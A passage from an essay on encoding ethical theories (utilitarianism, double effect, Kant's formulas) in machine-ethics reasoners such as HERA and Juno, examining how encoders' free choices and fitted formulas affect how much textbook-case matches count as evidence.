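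### An extra consequence

The utilitarian rule takes no account of intentions or causal routes, so it gives the same verdict in Encodings A and B. It does, however, depend on which consequences the encoder includes. Suppose she adds that people lose trust in hospitals if the surgeon operates:

```
trust_lost := operate        value −20
```

Operating now scores −1 + 5 − 20 = −16, while refraining still scores −4, so the utilitarian module forbids the operation, contrary to the textbook answer.

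The addition is realistic. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes voluntary organ donation as depending on public and professional trust, and *Double effect donation or bodily respect?* predicts disastrous social effects even if every donor volunteers. But adding lost trust changes the case, just as adding frightened patients does when some utilitarians include them. The figure of −20 has no source. Any cost above 8 would produce the same reversal.

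Even that threshold depends on how the encoder treats avoided harms. A death counts twice against the surgeon's option, which loses a point for the death and forgoes a point for survival, whereas the −20 for lost trust counts only once. If keeping the public's trust earns as many points as losing it subtracts, any penalty above 4 is enough to forbid the operation. With lost trust at −6, operating scores −2. Refraining scores −4 if preserved trust is worth nothing, so the module permits the operation, but it scores 2 if preserved trust is worth +6, so the module forbids it.

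Setting lost trust to −20 also changes the double-effect verdict in Encoding A. The direct consequences add up to −16, so the proportion condition fails and the module returns "forbidden". This matches the textbook verdict, but only because the operation's total harm outweighs its benefit. The module still does not classify the donor's death as a means.

Adding a consequence with a value of 0 can change a verdict. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives a version of the conditions used in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. It describes the means condition in the usual way, as a ban on using something bad to bring about something good. Its formula is stricter and requires everything that a bad consequence causes to be bad too. Suppose an encoder adds the dead man's funeral to the switch case and gives it a value of 0. His death causes the funeral, which is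 not bad, so this formula forbids throwing the switch. HERA's formula would still permit it.

### The man in the boat

Lindner and colleagues also encode a case in which an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person overboard, he will die but the three other passengers will live. Otherwise, all four will drown.

```
ship_sinks := not throw
man_dies   := throw or ship_sinks
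three_die  := ship_sinks
```

The man's death has a utility of −1 and the deaths of the three have −3, and their survival has the matching positive values. The crew intend to save the three. Throwing the man overboard scores −1 + 3 = 2. If the crew refrain, all four die, which scores −1 − 3 = −4, so the utilitarian rule permits only throwing him overboard.

The double-effect module also permits throwing the man overboard, which is surprising because the doctrine is supposed to rule out sacrificing one person to save others. Lindner and colleagues concede that this seems to violate the means condition, but they reply that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway.

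That is correct under their definition, but the act satisfies their means condition for a different reason, which is that the man's death is not a but-for cause of the rescue. If he somehow survived in the water, the boat would still be lighter and the three would still live. Now suppose that he alone would have survived the sinking, so that `man_dies := throw`. Throwing him overboard then causes his death but still does not violate the means condition. The direct consequences add up to 2, and double effect still permits the act. The boat case has the same structure as Encoding A of the transplant, in which the agent's action leads separately to the victim's death and to the rescue.

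Lindner and colleagues' explanation would determine the verdict under another of HERA's rules, the do-no-harm principle, which permits an action if and only if it causes nothing bad. This principle permits throwing the man overboard if he would have drowned anyway and forbids it if he would have survived.

Most people would probably say that the crew killed the man either way. Lindner and colleagues mention the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's more elaborate definitions of cause but consider them irrelevant to their paper. Those definitions matter in the boat case because they can hold some facts as they actually were while undoing the supposed cause. If we hold fixed that the ship stays afloat, the man lives when nobody throws him overboard, so throwing him counts as a cause of his death. Under that definition, the do-no-harm principle forbids throwing him.

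Whether the man "would have died anyway" also depends on the period the encoding covers. Suppose the boat would take an hour to sink. If `man_dies` means he dies within ten minutes, throwing him overboard is a but-for cause of his death. If it means he dies within two hundred years, nothing anyone does to him is a but-for cause of his death.

A mistake in a formula can also easily escape notice. Lindner and Möllney's printed definition of the do-no-harm principle counts a consequence as bad if its value is *above* zero. This is presumably a misprint, but the verdicts in their main example would not reveal it. In that example, a trolley threatens one person and the agent can divert it towards another. The correct rule forbids pulling the lever, because doing so causes the second person's death, and permits refraining, which causes nothing. The misprinted rule gives the same verdicts, but it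 forbids pulling the lever because doing so causes the first person's survival.

### A missing option

Each of these encodings has only two options, which can hide a fault in the principle formula. Suppose the bystander at the switch could also divert the trolley onto an empty track. Doing so would save everyone, for a total of 6, so the utilitarian rule would forbid diverting it towards the man. HERA's double-effect module would still permit that, because none of its five conditions compares an action with the alternatives.

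The omission matters because traditional statements of double effect include the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires the agent to avoid the bad effect if he can achieve the good one without it. The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that agents must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. A module without any such requirement can still give the textbook answer on the switch, the footbridge and the transplant, since each offers only one way to save the five.

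### A checklist of free choices

An encoder can identify her free choices by noting beside each line whether it comes from the story, the theory or her own decision. She should then change each of these choices separately, rerun every module and record which verdicts change. Some choices affect the verdict only in combination, such as the value of lost trust and the treatment of avoided harms, so she should also change them in pairs. If a choice flips a verdict, she needs to justify it without appealing to the textbook answer.

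This record matters even more if the theories share a formula. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) develops a framework in which consequentialism and theories inspired by double effect can share one decision rule and differ only in its inputs. An error in the inputs could then turn one theory into another.

| Free choice | What the encoder has to decide | A change that flips a verdict |
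|---|---|---|
| Variables | Which events are separate, and which consequences to include | Treating the removal of organs and the death as one event makes double effect forbid the transplant. |
| Causal links | What would still happen if one event did not | Making the organs depend on the donor's death, not on the operation, has the same effect. |
| Where harm is attached | Whether the act, an intermediate step or a later result is bad | A negative value for operating makes double effect forbid it. Dennis and Fisher consider moving the cost of electricity to a later result so that a smart home will evacuate people in a fire. |
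| Intentions | Whether the agent intends only the goal, or also the means and whatever is very close to them | Adding the donor's death to the surgeon's intentions makes double effect forbid the transplant. |
| Values | How bad each harm is, and whether avoiding it earns points | Without points for saving the five, double effect forbids throwing the switch. |
| Time horizon | When to stop counting consequences | If "dies" means "dies within ten minutes", the do-no-harm principle forbids throwing the man out of a slowly sinking boat. |
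| Options | Which alternatives the agent has | An empty third track makes utilitarianism forbid diverting the trolley towards the man. |

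## How published systems reached their matches

Papers on formalized theories rarely record the free choices their authors made, so a reader has to reconstruct them from the printed formulas and encodings. The reconstruction seldom shows whether the authors adjusted anything to get an answer, because a paper usually contains only the final version. But the reader can work out which lines a verdict depends on, whether the authors made the same choice in every case, and what reasons they gave.

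Fitting the encoding and fitting the formula leave different evidence. An encoder can change the verdict in one case by redescribing it, without affecting any other case, so different encodings of similar cases are a sign of fitting. A new formula for a principle applies to every case, so one fitted to a few cases is likely to give strange answers in cases that the authors did not publish.

### Kant's formula of humanity

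HERA's Kant module comes from Bentzen and Lindner's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2017). Lindner and Bentzen (2018) published a revised version under the same title. Their models list the people involved and the goals of each action, and use no numerical values. They also include an "affects" relation, in which the encoder records whom each action or consequence affects and whether the effect is positive or negative.

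In the definitions below, a is the action, p is a person and g is a goal. The letter v stands for the action or any of its consequences, and v ▷ p means v affects p, with a plus or minus sign where the direction of the effect matters.

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as an end | some g: g ▷₊ p, and no g: g ▷₋ p | At least one goal benefits the person and none harms them. |
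| Treated as a means, Reading 1 | some v and g: a ⇝ v, v ▷ p and v ⇝ g | Something that affects the person is a but-for cause of a goal. |
| Treated as a means, Reading 2 | some v: a ⇝ v and v ▷ p | The action, or something it causes, affects the person at all. |

An action is permissible if and only if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too.

In the switch case, the goals are the survival of the five. The workman's death affects him, but it causes none of the goals, because the five would still be safe if he survived. He is therefore not a means under Reading 1, and the module permits pulling the lever. Under Reading 2, he is a means because pulling the lever causes his death. No goal benefits him, so the module forbids pulling it.

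Bentzen and Lindner report both verdicts and let the modeller decide which reading is more useful. They think Reading 1 is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect of a Kantian. Having both helps anyone exploring interpretations of Kant, but it means the switch can't serve as a test, because one of the readings will match whichever answer a textbook attributes to Kant.

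Even with Reading 1 fixed, the verdict depends on where the encoder records the harm. The published encoding attaches it to the workman's failure to survive. If the encoder instead records that pulling the lever affects him negatively, he becomes a means under Reading 1, because the pull is a but-for cause of the five surviving, and the module forbids pulling. This alternative is plausible because Lindner and Bentzen attach an effect to the act itself in their encodings of suicide, amputation and a false promise.

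The difference has a fair defence. Suicide, amputation and borrowing are things an agent does to somebody, whereas a bystander does nothing to the workman except through the trolley. An encoder could adopt the rule that an effect belongs to the earliest event that happens to the person. That rule fits the published encodings. It also gives the textbook answers for the footbridge and the transplant, since the push happens to the man, the operation happens to the donor, and each is a but-for cause of the rescue. If the authors had stated such a rule before encoding the cases, the agreement would be much stronger evidence. Without one, another encoder can treat pulling the lever and killing the workman as the same act, as Lindner and Möllney allow for another of HERA's principles, and get the opposite verdict.

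### Suicide, neighbours and talents

The suicide encoding is very small. Bob is in pain and kills himself:

```
dead := suicide
goal of suicide: dead
suicide affects Bob (+)
```

The act affects Bob and causes his goal, so he is a means. The only goal is his death, which does not benefit him, so he is not an end. The module therefore forbids suicide. The plus sign does not change this result, because he would be a means with either sign.

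Adding one line, which records that death affects Bob positively because it ends his pain, makes Bob an end as well as a means, and the module then permits suicide. It permits amputation for the same reason. Cutting off Bob's leg harms him, but the goal is his survival, which benefits him.

Lindner and Bentzen leave the line out because death destroys Bob and so can't benefit him. This is a respectable reason, and they give it without appealing to the verdict. It is harder to reconcile with their trolley encoding, where a person's failure to survive affects that person negatively. The inconsistency doesn't affect the verdict, because suicide would still be forbidden if Bob's death were recorded as a harm. The choice of goal matters more, because Bob wants relief in the story but wants to be dead in the encoding. If the encoder made relief a separate consequence that benefits Bob, and made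 it the goal, the module would permit suicide again.

Kant also discusses a man who has everything he needs and doesn't help others. In the encoded version, Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The module permits both actions under either reading, but Kant thinks Bob has a duty to help. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires an agent to choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. With this principle added, Bob must rescue Alice.

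The authors made this change to the formula because the original did not give Kant's answer, and they say so. The change also has a basis in Kant's text, which asks everyone to further the ends of others as far as he can. But the principle gives wrong answers in similar cases. It counts people without weighing how much each gains, so if Bob could spend the same ten minutes bringing coffee to two colleagues, he would have to leave Alice and fetch the coffee. In the switch case under Reading 1, it turns the permission to pull the lever into a duty. It also leaves Bob very little latitude, though Kant's duty to help is usually understood as imperfect, requiring help only sometimes and to some extent.

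A less visible fix was available in the encoding. The published line makes Alice drown if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her:

```
drown := accident and not rescue
```

Bob always does exactly one of the two actions, so "not rescue" and "refrain" are true in the same situations the model allows. But they differ under an intervention. If refraining is made false and nothing else changes, Bob still hasn't rescued Alice and she still drowns, so refraining is not a but-for cause of her death. If the line for her death used `accident and refrain` instead, refraining would be a but-for cause. Alice would then be a means under Reading 2, and since no goal benefits her, the module would forbid refraining without any extra principle. (Reading 1 would still permit it, because refraining has no goals.) The authors added a general principle instead, which is riskier because it can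 fail on other cases, while a rewritten line affects only Alice.

Kant's remaining example concerns a man who neglects his talents. Lindner and Bentzen encode him as a gifted artist who prefers to enjoy life, and neither their definitions nor the meritorious principle forbids his laziness. They note that they could get the right verdict by adding people who would enjoy his art, but they decline to do so because Kant regards this as a duty to oneself, and they list the case as unsolved. This is the best evidence in the paper that they were not simply collecting matches. The original formula reproduces Kant's verdict in two of his four examples, a supplementary principle does so in a third, and neither does in the fourth. Lindner and Bentzen describe their examples as a way to discuss the principle's appeal, not a proof of it, and say that a correct interpretation of Kant was not their goal.

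Bentzen and Lindner later worked with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher on Juno, the re-implementation of HERA. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, summarizes the Kant formula slightly differently, so that only a consequence, and no longer the action itself, can make someone a means. Software that followed this wording would permit the suicide in the published example, because only the act affects Bob in that encoding. Anyone who reuses an old encoding with a newer version of a module should rerun it before quoting the old verdict.

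### An attempt to do without "affects"

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) criticizes the notion of affecting someone as informal and subjective. He formalizes a different statement of Kant's principle, the formula of universal law, under which people may act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for that purpose". Olson's program tests whether a contradiction follows from assuming that everyone with the purpose does the action and that the agent also acts on the maxim. If so, the maxim is impermissible.

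Many philosophers include the agent's circumstances in a maxim. Olson leaves them out because people could tailor them to get the permissibility judgments they want, but the background facts, which he chooses separately for each case, leave similar room for adjustment. In the false-promise case, a woman called Karli wants travel money and borrows it with no intention of repaying. Olson supplies the fact that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes a false one. The contradiction follows because, in a world where everyone in Karli's position lies, her own lie could not get her the money. But on this assumption, one liar in the actual world would already make her lie useless. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the standard logical quantifiers, "all" and "some", cannot express this. If the fact is replaced with one that allows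 for a few liars, his proof no longer works.

Olson also assumes that somebody has described the action properly. In his example, the program might permit a murder if it were redescribed as destroying a collection of cells. All three of his formal proofs end in "impermissible", so a program that forbade everything would reach the same three verdicts. He explains only informally why a surgeon may cut into a willing patient.

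### Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's "means"

Every module for double effect needs a test for when a bad effect is a means to a good one. HERA's test is whether the good effect would have happened without the bad effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, test whether it would have happened without the people and objects involved in the bad effect. Their operator works on a description of the situation written as a list of logical sentences:

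1. Take a bad effect that occurs before the good effect, such as the death of a man called P3, and list the names in it.
2. Delete every sentence in the description that contains one of those names.
3. If the remaining sentences imply that the good effect does not happen, the bad effect was a means to it.

The printed formula reverses the deletion, removing the sentences that do not mention P3 and keeping those that do. This is presumably a slip, since the accompanying prose is clear, but someone who programmed the operator from the formula alone would build a different one.

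The two simulations use two people on the main track instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. Diverting the trolley towards P3 satisfies all the formalized conditions, while pushing him in front of it satisfies all but the means condition. If P3 is deleted, the agent in the switch case can still divert the trolley and the two live, but in the footbridge case there is nobody to push and the two die. The operator thus gives the textbook answer in both cases.

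It also counts the donor in the transplant case as a means whether the encoder makes the organs depend on the operation or on the death, because deleting the donor deletes the organs too. Under HERA's means condition, the encoder's free choice between those two options decided the verdict.

But the simulations give little support to the operator, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used them to decide that it was good enough. They call the definition "far from perfect" but say it suffices "as a first cut", since it lets them simulate scenarios that psychologists had used to test whether human judgment follows the doctrine. Nothing in the paper suggests that they tried several definitions and kept the one that worked, and they took the idea from earlier work by the philosopher John Pollock. Still, they accepted the formula because it succeeded on two cases, so those cases cannot also confirm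 it.

The rest of the formalization contributed little to the difference between the verdicts. The authors wrote into the description an obligation to save the two people on the main track, and the program derived the agent's intentions from it, so in both cases the agent intended the rescue and nothing bad. They defend this by pointing out that subjects in the experiments were also explicitly told to save the people. Still, the intention condition passed because of the obligation the authors had added.

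The utility condition also needs a charitable reading. As printed, it credits an action for the bad states it ends. The two people on the main track are alive when the agent acts, so the action prevents their deaths rather than ending them. Unless "ending" includes preventing, only P3's death counts, and diverting the trolley fails the condition.

### Where the operator fails

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord identify one weakness themselves. If the two effects involve the same object, deleting that object removes both effects. Their example is a bat hitting a window and the window breaking. The answer is right in this case, but only because deleting the window also removes the breaking.

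The same thing can happen to a patient. Suppose a drug makes her nauseous on Monday and cures her by Friday, and the nausea contributes nothing to the cure. Deleting every sentence about the patient also deletes her recovery, so the operator classifies the nausea as a means and the module forbids the drug. Medicine is one of the main areas where people apply double effect, and the harm and the benefit there usually go to the same person.

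The verdict also depends on how the encoder divides facts into sentences. If one sentence gives the positions of all three people in the footbridge case, deleting the sentences that mention P3 also removes the other two from the track. They are then in no danger and survive without him, so his death no longer counts as a means. Splitting that sentence into three should restore the textbook answer, even though the situation is the same.

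The operator closely resembles the condition for "using" a person that Thomson proposed and then gave up because of the Loop case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord know of a similar case. They cite experiments that used 19 trolley problems and described four in detail. In the third of these, by their own account, most philosophers permit an action that double effect does not. They simulated only the first two. They also state that their version covers triple effect, which is supposed to permit the action in the third case, but their means condition looks likely to forbid it. Simulating that case would have shown which doctrine they had implemented.

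The paper also sketches a second definition of "means" that disagrees with the first. It is meant for planning programs, which represent each action by its preconditions and results. Under this definition, one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. Pushing the man off the bridge is a plan with only one action. Without a later action, nothing counts as a means, so this definition would not rule out the push.

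In 2017 the authors planned to simulate more complex cases and add reasoning about uncertainty. They had also left out one of their own conditions, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

Two earlier groups had implemented double effect with logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and draws conclusions from them. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) used counterfactuals to decide whether a harm is a means, whereas Berreby and colleagues (2015) deliberately avoided them. These are different theories of what a means is, but ordinary switch and footbridge cases may not distinguish them. A case in which the victim would have died anyway would be more likely to do so. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia published a broader framework in 2017 that can represent several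 ethical theories.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher describe a failure in their 2024 paper, which is unusual and makes it more informative than most reported successes. They used Juno's double-effect module to control a smart home. There is a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights, announce an evacuation, do both or do neither, and people can only leave if they can see. The main lines of the encoding, with zero values omitted, are:

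```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on                       value −1
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger      value 10
```

The −1 represents the resources the lights consume. The encoding also lists the effects the house intends: that the lights be on when it turns them on, and that people leave when it attempts an evacuation.

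The module refused to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher explain that the lights being on is both a bad effect and a but-for cause of everyone's safety, which violates the means condition. They admit that they did not fully understand the conditions when they wrote the encoding. They now lean towards treating resource consumption as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it is no longer on the causal path to safety.

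Their explanation is correct but incomplete. The table shows whether doing both meets each of the five double-effect conditions, first as printed, then with the cost moved to a new consequence called `electricity_consumed`, and finally with people's safety added to the house's intentions.

| Condition | As printed | Cost moved | Cost moved, safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Met | Met | Met |
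| Intention | Violated: the house intends `lights_on`, worth −1 | Met | Met |
| Aim | Violated: neither intended result is worth more than 0 | Violated | Met |
| Means | Violated: `lights_on` is a but-for cause of safety | Met | Met |
| Proportion | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 | Met: 9 | Met: 9 |

The printed encoding violates three conditions, and moving the negative value fixes only two of them. The house still intends nothing good, because the encoding gives people's leaving no value of its own and doesn't include their safety among the house's goals. For the same reason, the printed encoding forbids evacuation even in daylight, when the lights are irrelevant.

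Even the repaired column depends on using Dennis and Fisher's verbal statement of the intention condition, which requires intended results to have a value of zero or more. But their formula requires a value above zero. Under the formula, the house could not intend that people leave, and all three versions would forbid the evacuation.

An earlier version of the encoding, in Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, would have needed yet another change. It also assigns a value of −1 to people leaving the house. Since leaving is a means to safety, moving the negative value of the lights would not have been enough. Dennis and Fisher call their printed encoding a simplified version, and it omits the value for leaving, among other things.

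### What the 2021 paper left out

The case study in the 2021 paper on Juno is also a smart home, based on an example that the same four researchers had presented in 2018. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove, for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent, that the house evacuates if there is a fire, whatever else is happening. The case study does not include double effect. Dennis and Fisher explained three years later that they had held the example back partly because the four researchers could not agree on how to resolve it.

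Someone who read only the 2021 paper would have seen two theories, both successful. It is acceptable to leave an unresolved problem out of a conference paper, and the authors deserve credit for disclosing it later. But when a system supports several theories and its authors report results for only some of them, readers have reason to find out what happened with the others.

It also matters which component produced a match. The Kant module can only veto actions. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking them. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian module choose among the actions that the Kant module permitted. The proof about the "Kantian" agent shows that the Kant module did not block the evacuation, which the utilitarian module chose.

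Dennis has since worked on planning under uncertainty with Kolker and colleagues and on shared benchmarks for the field.

### Repair or fitting

A wrong verdict is a good reason to look for a mistake, but a change that removes the verdict isn't necessarily a correction. A change is a repair if the person making it can justify it without mentioning the wanted verdict, and then applies it wherever the same justification holds, even when the result is unwelcome. If the wanted verdict is the only reason for the change, the system is being fitted to the answer. The same edit can be either, depending on the author's reasons and whether they apply it consistently.

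Adding safety to the house's intentions is probably a repair. In 2021 Dennis and colleagues replaced the hand-written goals in the Kant module with a rule because they found that users had trouble specifying each action's goals. The user states the goals of the system as a whole, and a consequence counts as a goal of an action if it is one of those goals and the action causes it. Their example lists safety as a system goal. If the rule were applied to double effect, the house would intend people's safety and would no longer intend the lights for their own sake. The intention and aim conditions would then hold, and the rule existed before anyone published the failure.

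The negative value assigned to the lights is harder to handle. A lamp shines because current flows through it, and without electricity the house would stay dark and people could not leave. An accurate encoding therefore makes electricity consumption a but-for cause of the escape, which violates the means condition again. Dennis and colleagues mention environmental damage as the reason for giving the lights a negative value. That damage does not cause the escape, since the lamp would shine just as brightly if somebody prevented it. This suggests a general rule of assigning a negative value to whatever is bad in itself and leaving its causes neutral. The rule is not specific to fires or evacuations, so it meets the first requirement for a repair.

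The rule then has to apply to other cases. In the transplant case, only the donor's death is bad in itself, and removing the organs causes it. An encoder who follows the rule and uses Encoding A therefore gets a module that permits killing the donor. If she follows the rule for the smart home but attaches the harm to the operation in the transplant case, she needs another reason for the difference. Otherwise she is choosing the rule by its results.

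The same problem arises in the group's own smart-home example. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) consider a house that could turn on a video game to keep a child quiet. Playing is bad for the child, and the quiet is good for the mother. They report that double effect requires the house to refrain, because the alternatives use a bad effect to obtain a good one, and they call this the correct choice under the principle. As in the fire case, a small cost comes on the way to a benefit. If the cost of lighting belongs to a later result, perhaps the harm of the game does too, since it might be lost sleep or a missed afternoon outdoors. Playing would then satisfy the means condition. The group accepted the verdict when the benefit was a quiet child but looked for a mistake when it was escape from a fire. In the same poster, they propose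 using model checking to see whether an encoding "conforms to our intuitions about ethical action". This is a sensible way to find errors, but an encoder who keeps revising until the check passes is fitting the encoding to those intuitions.

The builder could instead change the formula. Double effect is a doctrine about harm, and a slightly higher electricity bill is not obviously the kind of harm it concerns. The module treats anything with a negative value as an evil, so if spending money has a negative value, it forbids buying medicine for a sick child. The builder could apply the intention and means conditions only to serious harms to people and leave other negative effects to the proportion condition. The doctrine itself justifies this restriction, which would permit the smart home's action without changing the verdict on the transplant. However, the builder would have to choose how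 serious a harm must be, and make that choice before looking at more cases.

In the smart home case, Dennis and Fisher wanted the house to evacuate its occupants because no system installed in a home should leave people in a fire, not because double effect required it. If the doctrine did forbid using a small harm as a means, a module that refused to evacuate them would be applying the doctrine correctly but would be unfit for use. The builder could then add a safety rule that overrides the ethical module during a fire, and leave the double-effect encoding unchanged.

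## What a match is worth as evidence

A reader who doesn't know how many encodings a builder tried can still judge how strong the evidence from a match is by asking how likely the match would have been if the module misrepresented its theory. If such a module would probably have matched the textbook answers too, the match is weak evidence, even if the builder was honest.

### The likelihood ratio

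The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

> likelihood ratio = P(match, if the module is faithful) ÷ P(match, if it is not)

A ratio above 1 supports fidelity, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the reader's probability unchanged. To update her prior probability, she converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. A prior of 30%, for example, is odds of 3 to 7.

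Suppose a builder tests a module on four cases. A faithful module always gives the textbook answer, and an unfaithful one gives it half the time. The four results are independent. If the builder fixes the encodings in advance, an unfaithful module matches all four answers with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A full match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the odds that the module is faithful from 3:7 to 48:7, or from a probability of 30% to about 87%.

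Now suppose the encoder may revise an encoding whenever the verdict is wrong. If she finds an acceptable-looking revision 80% of the time, an unfaithful module matches each answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and four matches raise the probability that the module is faithful from 30% to only about 40%. If she can repair every wrong verdict, an unfaithful module always matches and the probability stays at 30%.

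| Wrong verdicts the encoder can repair | Chance that an unfaithful module matches all four | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fidelity, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 16 | 87% |
| 20% | 13% | 7.7 | 77% |
| 50% | 32% | 3.2 | 58% |
| 80% | 66% | 1.5 | 40% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 30% |

Adding more cases helps only slowly. With an 80% repair rate, the builder would need 27 matches to get a ratio of 16, compared with four when the encodings are fixed.

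These figures are only illustrative. They depend little on the assumption that a faithful module never fails. If it gave the textbook answer 90% of the time on each fixed encoding, the ratio of 16 would drop to about 10.5 and the ratio of 1.5 to about 1.4. They depend much more on the assumption that the four cases are independent. The footbridge and the transplant have a similar structure, so a module that forbids one will probably forbid the other. If all four cases always succeeded or failed together, an unfaithful module would match all four half the time, and the ratio would be only 2 even with fixed encodings.

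The 50% success rate of unfaithful modules is an average over all the ways a module can be wrong, and some are much harder to detect than others. The textbook answers for Kant and double effect are the same in all three cases, so matching them gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between a faithful Kant module and one that actually implements double effect.

Nobody has measured the repair rate for any published system. A reader can estimate it roughly from a record of free choices by counting the cases in which a defensible change would reverse the verdict. The transplant is one such case, since changing a single line would reverse it. But a match's value as evidence depends on how often the encoder would actually make such a change. Lindner and Bentzen's refusal to repair the case of the lazy artist makes their successes more credible, even though the failure counts against their formula.

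### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the nineteenth century. They distinguish prediction, in which a theory implies a result that nobody used to construct it, from accommodation, in which someone builds the theory to fit a known result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". The researcher who revised her footbridge encoding until it returned "forbidden" was accommodating the textbook answer.

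On the simplest view, a prediction has to come before anyone knows the result, which would disqualify every canonical case because the textbook answers are older than the modules. Most of the later literature instead uses use-novelty, which counts a result as new if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, but he did not use it to construct general relativity. Similarly, a builder could write a Kant module using only the false promise and the suicide, then run it on the footbridge. The result would be use-novel even if she had known the textbook answer for years. But what she knows may influence her choices without her noticing, which is a reason to test modules on cases their encoders have not seen.

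The builder's history matters as evidence, even though a formula and four encodings return the same verdicts whoever wrote them and in whatever order. The philosopher Patrick Maher explains why with a thought experiment about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, repeats the results and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. The second person's guess about the last toss is far more credible. She had only a (1/2)⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck, so she very probably has a reliable method. Similarly, success on use-novel cases suggests that a builder has a reliable way of turning a prose theory into rules, which gives some reason to trust the module on other cases.

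Marc Lange changes the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern that connects the tosses. In the original example, the sequence looks like what Lange calls an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which confirming one gives no support to the others. A module can have the same defect. If the encoder decides separately in each case whether to attach the harm to the act or to a later result, success on the footbridge gives less reason to expect success on the next case than if she follows one stated convention throughout, and in fact gives little. A reader can check which she did from the printed encodings, without knowing how she arrived at them.

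### Free choices as adjustable parameters

Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Hitchcock and Sober's remark that "Accommodation is easy", since someone can always find a hypothesis that fits a given set of data after the fact. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Overfitting happens when a hypothesis fits the errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. For example, a curve with four adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any four measurements taken at different times. If the measurements contain errors, the curve reproduces them and often predicts the next measurement worse than a straight line would.

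Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) brought a statistical treatment of this problem into philosophy. It comes from Hirotugu Akaike, who found a way to estimate how accurately a family of curves will predict new data. The estimate is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the existing data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An additional parameter is therefore worthwhile only if it raises that logarithm by more than one.

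Free choices in an encoding resemble adjustable parameters. If each of four encodings contains one choice that can flip its verdict, the encoder has four adjustments for four answers. Akaike's formula doesn't apply directly, because it assumes many noisy measurements from one source, whereas each of these choices affects only its own case. Textbook answers can also be wrong. Thomson withdrew her verdict on the bystander case, and a module fitted to her old verdict will reproduce any mistake in it. If each of four textbook answers had a 90% chance of being what the theory implies, even a faithful module with accurate encodings would miss at least one about a third of the time. A perfect score on contested cases may therefore be a sign of fitting.

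An encoder best preserves the value of a match as evidence by using one convention for all the cases. Suppose she has two acceptable conventions for recording harm, and under either one an unfaithful module has an independent 50% chance of matching the textbook answer on each case. If she must use the same convention throughout, the module gets two attempts at matching all four answers, and at least one succeeds about 12% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8. If she may choose between the same two conventions separately for each case, the chance of a match rises to 75% per case and 32% overall, and the ratio falls to about 3.

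John Worrall makes a related point about fitted data. He divides a scientific theory into a core claim and parameters that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports that value for the wavelength only if something else supports the wave theory, and it does not support the wave theory itself.

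The footbridge verdict works similarly for the researcher who used it to revise her encoding. If other evidence shows her Kant formula is right, the verdict is a reason to think the new encoding is right, but it gives her no additional reason to accept the formula.

Worrall's criterion is whether the theorist *needed* the result to fix the parameter, which may differ from whether she used it. Even if a builder has already seen the textbook answer, the match can still support her formula if she can derive her encoding from the story and a general convention, because she could have reached the same encoding without the textbook. Worrall illustrates this by contrasting Copernicus and Ptolemy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which follows naturally if the Earth is a moving planet. Ptolemy's followers could also account for this, but they had to add epicycles (smaller circles on which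 the planets move) and adjust them to fit.

### When fitted data still count

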